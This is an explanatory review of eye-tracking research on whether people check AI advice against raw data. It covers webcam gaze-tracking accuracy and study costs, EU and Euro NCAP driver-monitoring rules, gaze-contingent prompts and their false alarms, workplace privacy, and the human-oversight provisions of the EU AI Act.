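It may be more useful to compare how a person looks at correct outlines with how they look at wrong ones. Gouraud and colleagues note that readers whose minds are wandering react less to difficult passages. Similarly, a forecaster who spends no longer on the ratio map where it conflicts with an outline than where it matches is probably not comparing the two. Researchers would need many outlines to establish this, because one long look at a conflict could easily be chance.

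## Webcam eye tracking in online studies of AI advice

Planted errors have to be rare, so a study of how people handle them needs many participants. Most of the gaze studies of AI advice described above had between 10 and 60 participants. With webcams, many people can take part from home at the same time, without an experimenter. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026) recorded about 600 people in 36 hours of data collection.

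### How a webcam estimates gaze

Webcams lack the infrared lamp that most laboratory trackers use, so the software must estimate gaze from how the eyes look in ordinary video. *WebGazer* (Papoutsaki, Daskalova and colleagues, 2016) introduced a free program of the same name that does this in a web browser.

Face-detection software finds the eyes in each video frame. WebGazer shrinks the image of each eye to a greyscale patch of 6 by 10 pixels, so the two eyes give 120 brightness values. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get the horizontal position of gaze. Another set of weights gives the vertical position.

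To find the weights, WebGazer assumes that people look at the cursor when they click. For the horizontal position, it chooses the weights w that minimise:

Σᵢ (xᵢ − w·vᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ is the horizontal position of click i, and vᵢ is the list of brightness values at that moment. The first term is the total squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the program could fit a few clicks perfectly but predict the next glance very inaccurately.

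People checking AI advice mostly read, and may click only to give their answer, which leaves WebGazer few clicks to calibrate from. Experimenters usually calibrate it beforehand by having participants click on or look at a series of points. Papers also need to state which version of WebGazer was used because, according to its website, the current program no longer matches the one in the 2016 paper.

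Newer trackers use neural networks. Belopolsky and Perdreau tested Chiasm, which predicts gaze from a single webcam image and then adjusts the prediction through calibration. Chiasm runs almost in real time. FAZE, a model that needs more computation, processed only about one frame per second, so researchers had to record participants' faces and analyse the video later.

### How far off the estimates are

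In WebGazer's original laboratory test, its estimates differed from those of a cheap infrared tracker by 4.17 degrees on average, but only four people contributed data. Semmelmann and Weigelt tested it more thoroughly in 2018 and found an average error of 207 pixels online and 172 in the laboratory, according to *Webcam-based online eye-tracking for behavioral research* (Yang and Krajbich, 2021). Most of the error therefore seems to come from the method rather than from conditions in people's homes. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* (2024) also found no notable difference between the two settings.

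Belopolsky and Perdreau compared Chiasm with WebGazer in two groups of 101 people at home. They measured the error just after calibration with pulsating targets, again with static targets, and once more after a three-minute game that encouraged participants to move their heads:

| Average error | Chiasm | WebGazer |
|---|---|---|
| Just after calibration | 2.2 cm | 4.5 cm |
| With static targets | 3.0 cm | 5.6 cm |
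| After the game | 3.6 cm | 6.2 cm |

Belopolsky and Perdreau founded the company that makes Chiasm, so an independent test would be valuable. Their headline figure of about 2.3 degrees, from the full sample of 505 people, comes from the best moment of the session. The last row is a better guide for a study in which people read and judge AI advice for several minutes.

Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, recorded 42 readers with a laboratory tracker and a webcam at the same time. The webcam used Labvanced, a commercial platform with a previously reported error of about 1.45 degrees. Its horizontal estimates were off by 0.25 degrees on average, but the standard deviation was about 5 degrees. Its vertical estimates were off by 3.5 degrees on average,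 which could assign a look to the wrong line or panel.

Poor calibration makes webcam eye tracking much less accurate. In *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026) tested the 2016 version of WebGazer with a single click per calibration point and found average errors of about 10 to 14 degrees. Errors were smaller with more calibration points and with targets that stayed on screen longer, though they could not rule out effects of practice or fatigue.

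### Delays and missed looks

*What Shapes Participant Data Quality?*, a review of 40 studies by Lau and Kasneci (2026), reports that webcam trackers typically record 12 to 30 gaze positions per second, though Labvanced reached about 57. A slow computer can lower the rate further. In a pilot study by Yang and Krajbich, the time between WebGazer's gaze estimates grew from 95 to 680 milliseconds by halfway through, long enough to miss whole fixations. They traced the problem to unnecessary calculations, and removing these cut the time to 20 to 30 milliseconds.

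Effects also tend to appear later in webcam data. Lau and Kasneci give typical delays of 200 to 700 milliseconds, although one study found only 50. A delay of 300 milliseconds hardly changes dwell share over a 20-second decision, but it matters much more when researchers want to know whether someone looked at the evidence before or after a recommendation appeared.

The webcam can also miss looks altogether. In Serrano-Carot's study, certain target words averaged about 8 degrees wide, far larger than normal text. Readers skipped these words on first reading about a fifth of the time according to the laboratory tracker, but more than half the time according to the webcam data. A researcher studying AI advice could wrongly conclude that people had ignored a sentence they had read.

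### What the error does to sample size

At a viewing distance of 65 cm, an error of 4 degrees is about 4.5 cm, or more than seven rows of the blood table in the potassium example, so only a few large areas are practical. Serrano-Carot and colleagues note that WebGazer studies tend to succeed when they divide the screen into halves or quarters, while one that used smaller objects, closer together, failed to reproduce a well-known effect.

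Psarra's laptop had a screen 28.8 cm wide and 18 cm high. If looks were spread evenly over such a screen and the errors were normally distributed with an average size of 6.2 cm, the software would assign about 86% of looks to the correct half of the screen, but only about 68% to the correct quarter.

Now suppose the raw data fill one half, the AI's advice fills the other, and the software assigns 85% of looks correctly. If a participant's true dwell share on the data is p, the recorded share will be:

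0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.70p

True shares of 30% and 50% become 36% and 50%, so a difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14, or 70% of its size. The number of participants needed to detect a difference is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference. If the variance stays the same, the study needs 1/0.70², or about twice as many people:

| Looks assigned to the correct half | Share of the true difference that remains | Participants needed |
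|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 90% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 85% | 70% | 2.0 times as many |
| 75% | 50% | 4.0 times as many |

For example, researchers might want to compare people who catch an AI's error with people who miss it. Suppose a quarter of participants catch the error, and they spend 10 percentage points more of their time looking at the data than the others do, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. A study with a perfect tracker would need about 170 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study using a webcam that assigns 85% of looks correctly would need about 340.

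Webcam tracking may also change how much gaze measurements vary between participants. Assigning gaze to the wrong part of the screen makes real differences between people look smaller, which lowers the variance, but some people's webcams work much worse than others', which raises it. Lau and Kasneci report that webcam studies typically find effects 40% to 60% as large as those in the laboratory. If that holds for AI advice, researchers would need about three to six times as many people as in a laboratory study.

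Webcam error distorts cross-check counts more than dwell share. If a participant makes 20 fixations on the advice and never looks at the data, and each fixation independently has a 15% chance of being recorded in the wrong half of the screen, the record will show on average about three fixations on the data and five cross-checks. The chance that it will show no fixations on the data is 4%. In practice, errors in successive fixations tend to go in the same direction, which would produce fewer false cross-checks. Even so, webcams are poorly suited to identifying people who never looked at the data, which is what laboratory trackers do best.

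### Lost participants and consent to home video

Yang and Krajbich recruited 125 people, of whom 49 passed calibration and completed the study. The researchers analysed gaze data from 38, or 30% of those recruited. In a study using the FAZE model, researchers kept data from 65 of 118 participants (55%). Lau and Kasneci, who used the commercial platform RealEye, kept data from 205 of 228 (90%). To get 340 usable participants, researchers would have to recruit about 380 people at the highest of these rates and about 1,120 at the lowest.

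In the Chiasm study, 91% of the participants who contributed data to every test met the calibration standard. This figure excludes people who gave up earlier.

The losses can also make the sample less representative. Glasses increased Chiasm's error from 3.7 to 5.0 cm in the final test, and Serrano-Carot's team excluded people who wore them. Excluding them from a study of AI advice would remove many older people, who may use AI differently.

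Participants also have to give a website permission, through their browser, to use the camera in their home. WebGazer processes the images on the participant's own computer, so only estimated gaze positions leave it. Lau and Kasneci told participants that "no video or audio recordings are stored", and RealEye makes a similar promise in *For study participants*. Researchers who analyse the video later need specific consent to record and store people's faces, and the recordings could also show their homes or other members of the household. If the images are discarded, however, researchers can't go back to find out why a gaze recording was poor.

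Some people will refuse webcam eye tracking, and those who care most about privacy may also be more suspicious of AI. *Webcam Eye-Tracking Compendium*, a collection of guides for researchers, describes a study of whether online participants will accept a webcam requirement and whether it deters people from using AI to answer surveys. Such AI use would be a particular problem in research on AI advice, because a participant who secretly consults a chatbot is no longer working unaided.

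### Cost per usable participant

Webcam studies may save little on payments to participants. Lau and Kasneci paid £4.27 for a session of about 20 minutes, or roughly £12.80 an hour. If they paid all 228 recruits, each of the 205 usable recordings cost £4.75. Serrano-Carot's team paid £10 for about 45 minutes in a London laboratory. At that rate, a usable 20-minute recording would cost £4.44 if no data were lost.

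In the example above, payments would total about £750 for 170 people in the laboratory and £1,600 for 340 usable participants online. The online study is still cheaper for a team that would otherwise have to buy a tracker. Papoutsaki and colleagues wrote in 2016 that typical eye trackers cost thousands of dollars, and Serrano-Carot's team still describes a modern, high-precision one as a substantial investment for many researchers. A £5,000 tracker would add about £29 per person to a study of 170 people, but £5 per person if the laboratory used it for 1,000 people.

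A laboratory that already owns a tracker would mainly save staff time by going online, since testing 170 people one at a time for 20 minutes each takes about 57 hours. WebGazer is free, but Labvanced requires a paid licence. Screening people early also reduces the cost of failures. Yang and Krajbich ended the study for anyone who failed calibration three times and paid them 50 cents.

### A study that webcams could support

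No published online study appears to have used webcams to test whether people check AI advice against raw data. Chanda's team recorded some dermatologists' eye movements by webcam, but the combined fixation counts don't show whether the dermatologists checked the AI's diagnosis against the lesion.

Lau and Kasneci's participants answered questions from an AI job interviewer, so they had no advice to check. The researchers drew large areas around the interviewer's face and body, which suits a webcam. *RelEYEance* has the closest result to build on. In its AI-assisted monitoring task, gaze patterns related to verification distinguished appropriate reliance on AI alarms from relying on them too much or too little.

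An online study could show participants an AI's answer on one half of the screen and the source document on the other. On Psarra's laptop, a blank strip 4 cm wide down the middle would raise the share of looks assigned to the correct half from about 86% to 91%. Showing the source on the left for some participants and on the right for others would keep a sideways error from favouring either the answer or the source.

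Most of the answers would be right, and one near the end would contradict its source. The researchers could then compare each person's dwell share on the source for the wrong answer with their dwell share on the sources for correct answers of similar length. A constant calibration error would affect both similarly, so it would distort this comparison less than a comparison between people. Regular drift checks, like those in Yang and Krajbich's experiment, would also help.

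The webcam could not show whether a participant had read the sentence that contradicted the AI. The researchers could instead ask anyone who rejects an answer to click on the sentence that proves it wrong.

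## Systems that respond when the user has not looked

In most of the studies so far, researchers analysed gaze after participants had made their decisions. A gaze-contingent system, which changes what it does according to where the user looks, can respond while the user still has time to check. The most familiar example is a car that films the driver's eyes and warns them if they look away from the road for too long.

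This matters most in a car that steers and controls its own speed but needs the driver to supervise it. The road is the raw data, and a driver who isn't watching it can't catch the car's mistakes. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a fatal 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian in Phoenix. The backup driver had been watching television on her phone.

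### The European rule and the safety ratings

The EU requires a distraction warning system in new types of vehicle. According to the UK Government, this has applied since 7 July 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out how the system must work:

1. It switches on automatically above 20 km/h and has up to a minute of driving to calibrate itself.
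2. It times how long the driver's gaze stays in a low zone, which starts 30 degrees below eye level and includes the driver's lap. A very brief look elsewhere doesn't reset the timer. The carmaker decides how brief, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds.
3. It must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after at most 6 seconds at lower speeds. In difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared, it may take another 1.5 seconds.
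4. The warning must be visual and also use sound, vibration or both. It may grow stronger until the driver looks up.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. At 130 km/h, it covers 126 metres.

By default, the low zone leaves out the windows and a margin of 10 degrees around them, so a driver could stare at a shop through the side window without getting a warning. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. The carmaker may let the system switch off automatically during assisted driving if the assistance has its own suitable driver monitoring, so the time limits above don't necessarily apply to a driver supervising automation.

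In March 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the European one (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025).

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars and rates their safety, asks for more. In its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), driver monitoring accounts for 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement. The protocol counts any single look away from the road ahead that lasts 3 to 4 seconds, including a look at a passenger's face or out of a side window. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets the carmaker choose the exact limit within that range. Short glances also count if they add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds.

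To earn full marks, the car has to do more than warn the driver, for example by making its collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive while the driver is distracted. If the driver still hasn't looked at the road 3 seconds after a warning, the car may classify them as unresponsive. In some cars, an emergency function then slows the car and steers it to a safe place to stop.

### Long glances and crashes

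Both limits are longer than the glances that researchers consider risky. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, cite studies that put the risky glance length at about 2 seconds, and one that found frequent glances of more than 1.7 seconds just before safety-critical events. A review for the European Commission cites a threshold of more than 2 seconds in total spent looking away from the road within any 6 seconds. A warning set that low would interrupt many ordinary looks at the dashboard, and the EU rule requires carmakers to minimise false alarms.

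These studies link long glances to danger, but they don't show that warnings prevent crashes. Drivers may ignore a warning, switch it off or look up too late. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare crash rates for similar cars with and without the system, driven by similar people.

### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what happens when drivers do keep their eyes on the road. In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

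Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

Victor and his co-authors attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. Presumably many of the drivers saw the object and waited for the car to deal with it. The setting may have contributed, since people on a test track may assume the experimenters won't let them get hurt, and a garbage bag is not very alarming. But the pilots who read VNAV ALT and did nothing made a similar mistake with a much less conspicuous sign.

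*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports similar evidence from a simulator experiment. Drivers supervising automation began to brake or steer significantly later than drivers in manual control, and came closer to a collision. There was little sign that they had looked at the hazards later. The only significant difference in time to first look involved a pedestrian who did not become a hazard, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance.

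A system that counts looks would have rated all 21 of Victor's drivers as fully attentive. It could have warned the Uber driver, but warnings to look at the road would not help someone already looking at it. Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that doesn't depend on the driver or a design that leaves no doubt that the driver must share control. With the potassium recommendation, a doctor might likewise read the high result in the blood table and assume that the software had already taken it into account.

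### Giving more help or taking it away

A system that detects an inattentive user can take over or hand control back. Cabrall and colleagues compared these two responses in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people drove at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times during each drive. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds, and then the automation took over. In the forced condition, the automation steered until they looked away, and then they had to steer. In both conditions, the system switched back after they had looked at the road for about 4.5 seconds.

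| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the lane centre (median) | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 (median) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Participants looked away more when they had the backup, which was reasonable because its steering never failed. With imperfect automation, looking away more could be dangerous. Participants also appeared to look away slightly more in the forced condition than in manual driving, although that condition was supposed to bring their attention back to the road.

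An aid that withholds its advice until the user checks the data resembles the forced condition, because users who don't look lose help. The consequences are milder, though, since a doctor only has to wait for a recommendation, while a driver suddenly has to steer while holding a CD.

### Prompts on decision aids

The potassium software could hide the recommendation until the doctor has looked at the blood table, highlight the potassium row if the doctor tries to accept without looking, or ask whether the doctor has seen today's result.

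Hiding the recommendation makes the doctor look at the data first, but it may not stop the doctor from following a wrong recommendation afterward. In Pesapane's study, radiologists without heatmaps switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one about a third of the time, even after giving their own rating first.

Some evidence for highlighting comes from a driving simulator experiment by Pomarjanschi and others, described in *Gaze-contingent interfaces* (Addi, 2022). The display highlighted dangerous events that drivers weren't looking at. Drivers noticed these events 23% sooner and had fewer collisions. But the system has to identify which events are dangerous. Software that could detect which blood result contradicted its advice could correct the advice instead, so a real aid would have to highlight the data most relevant to each recommendation, whether or not there was a conflict.

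Addi's own experiment, for a master's thesis at Delft, tested placing the message where the driver was already looking. Sixteen Mercedes-Benz employees sat in a mock-up of a car and did memory and arithmetic tasks on its central screen. From time to time, a message told them to touch the steering wheel. They took 1.60 seconds on average to look at the message when it appeared behind the steering wheel, and 0.33 seconds when it appeared on the screen they were using.

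The thesis reports that the interruption lowered performance on a letter-comparison task by 11.7%. However, the individual scores in its appendix come to about 90% correct with the message in its fixed place and 91% with the message on the screen in use, so the reported drop may be a mistake. Performance on the other task did not differ significantly.

The faster response is also weak evidence of the value of eye tracking. The tasks were always on the central screen, so the message always appeared there. A car without an eye tracker could have shown it there as well. Participants could also respond by touching the wheel without looking at the road. A message over the potassium recommendation would have the same weakness if the doctor could dismiss it without looking at the table.

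### An assistant that uses gaze to choose what to explain

In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant that looks for signs of difficulty in people's gaze. Participants read short passages while wearing glasses that recorded their eyes and the scene in front of them. Every half second, a language model noted the word or object they were looking at. Afterwards, the model used these notes to list what they had probably found difficult, and a voice assistant discussed it with them. Each participant also read a passage with an assistant that guessed the difficulties from the text alone.

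The 36 participants then answered three factual questions about each passage. They got 96.3% right with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% with the other, a significant difference of eight correct answers across the group. Their scores on defining terms and understanding concepts rose by less, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The assistant gave its help afterwards because earlier versions had interrupted people while they were reading. The interruptions often came at bad moments and frustrated users, even when the assistant had correctly identified the difficulty. This is a serious obstacle for a decision aid, which has to prompt users before they act on wrong advice. Danry and colleagues also did not test whether their assistant helped people catch an AI's mistakes.

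Several participants complained that the assistant treated rereading as a sign of struggle. One said they best understood the parts they reread. Another was comparing two terms, but the assistant treated this as a sign that they needed both defined. If Ben used such an assistant with the potassium screen, it might interrupt his seven cross-checks with a definition of potassium.

Danry and colleagues recommend that an assistant treat its interpretation as a guess, ask the user whether the guess is right, and make it easy to reject. They acknowledge that constant questions would become a burden.

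### False alarms

Tracker errors are more disruptive when a system acts on them immediately. In Cabrall's study, the tracker sometimes failed to detect a driver's eyes, and the system counted the missing data as looking away. For a few participants, the automation took over when they were supposed to be watching the road, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the tracker had failed or the driver had looked away.

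Drivers have reported similar problems with sensors that check for hands on the wheel. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some Tesla users said the car had warned them or switched off its assistance even though they were holding the wheel. One worried that the sudden loss of assistance could cause an accident.

False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as people check more carefully. Suppose an aid prompts every doctor who accepts a recommendation without a recorded look at the data. The tracker misses 5% of real looks, and it wrongly records a look in 10% of the cases where the doctor didn't look. For 1,000 recommendations, the prompts would be:

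| Cases in which the doctor looks | Correct prompts | False prompts | Share of prompts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 98% | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The most careful doctors would therefore find the system least reliable and might learn to dismiss its prompts, as baggage screeners do when most alarms are false.

Designers can reduce the problem by making the system wait longer before it warns, and the extra 1.5 seconds in the EU rule has this effect, among others. They can also test with a wider range of people. The EU's spot checks can use a test driver with no glasses or facial hair, unless the carmaker chooses otherwise. Euro NCAP requires systems to work with clear glasses, long beards, face masks and all skin tones. If dark sunglasses stop the system from working, it must notify the driver within ten seconds. A medical aid could likewise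 notify the doctor that it has lost track of their eyes, instead of warning them that they haven't looked.

### Looking to satisfy the system

Some of Cabrall's participants looked back and forth between the CDs and the road so quickly that the system never recorded the 1.5 seconds of looking away needed to trigger a response. They may not have been trying to avoid a response, but a driver could do the same deliberately.

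The EU rule has a similar gap. Suppose a carmaker's system ignores glances out of the low zone that last less than 0.3 seconds. A driver could repeatedly read a phone in their lap for 3 seconds and then glance at the road for half a second, spending 86% of the time looking at the phone without ever getting a warning. Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances would catch this driver in less than 12 seconds, but someone who knew that limit could still look away from the road for almost a third of the time.

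Looking may become a worse sign of verification once a system demands it, even if no one cheats. In the invented example of 200 weather forecasters, 48 of the 120 who looked at the right place caught the error, as did 2 of the 80 who didn't look. If a system made all 200 look, the 40% catch rate among the original 120 might not hold, so 80 of them would not necessarily catch the error.

But the 120 chose to look, perhaps because they were already suspicious or knew what to compare. If a prompt makes the other 80 look too, and eight of them catch the error, the total rises only from 50 to 56. The detection rate among those who looked falls from 40% to 28%. The gaze record also no longer helps to identify who missed the error, because everyone has looked.

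Designers could make the rule harder to satisfy with a token glance, for instance by requiring a minimum total viewing time, but this would delay experts who can read a potassium result in a quarter of a second. A better safeguard is to judge the system by users' decisions rather than their gaze. Researchers could randomly assign which users get the prompts, plant a few errors and count how many each group catches. They should also record how long decisions take and how often users reject correct advice, since a prompt could make people too suspicious.

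### Gaze records at work

A hospital or airline that installed such a system would have to decide what to do with the recordings. Under the EU's rule for cars, the system must not identify the driver, may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, and must operate as a closed loop. A hospital aid could follow the same principle by deleting each gaze position as soon as it had been used to determine whether to prompt the doctor.

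Managers may want to keep a record of what each employee looked at. It could help with training or with investigating an accident, but it could also become evidence against someone. If the tracker misses 5% of looks, a doctor who checks the data for all of 1,000 recommendations will appear to have skipped about 50 of them, and one of those might be the case that harmed a patient. A doctor who knows this may look at the data just so the tracker records it, which would make the record less useful for training as well.

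Eye recordings can also contain information unrelated to checking. Euro NCAP awards points to driver monitoring systems that detect drowsiness or impairment from alcohol or drugs. An employer with similar equipment could learn about an employee's health or private life. Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, an employee may also find it hard to refuse to be recorded.

Another problem is that eye-tracking glasses film whatever is in front of the wearer, which in a hospital includes patients and colleagues. Danry and colleagues recommend that such systems keep as little raw data as possible, explain what they record and infer, let users control when they record, and extend these protections to other people in the video. These concerns are the researchers' own, as the complaints they report from participants were mainly about the assistant misreading their behaviour.

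### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and medicine. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the systems provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

The article doesn't mention gaze or eye tracking, and it doesn't require proof that a user checked a particular recommendation. A provider could support oversight with gaze-based prompts, but also with training, clearer displays or warnings about known errors. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.
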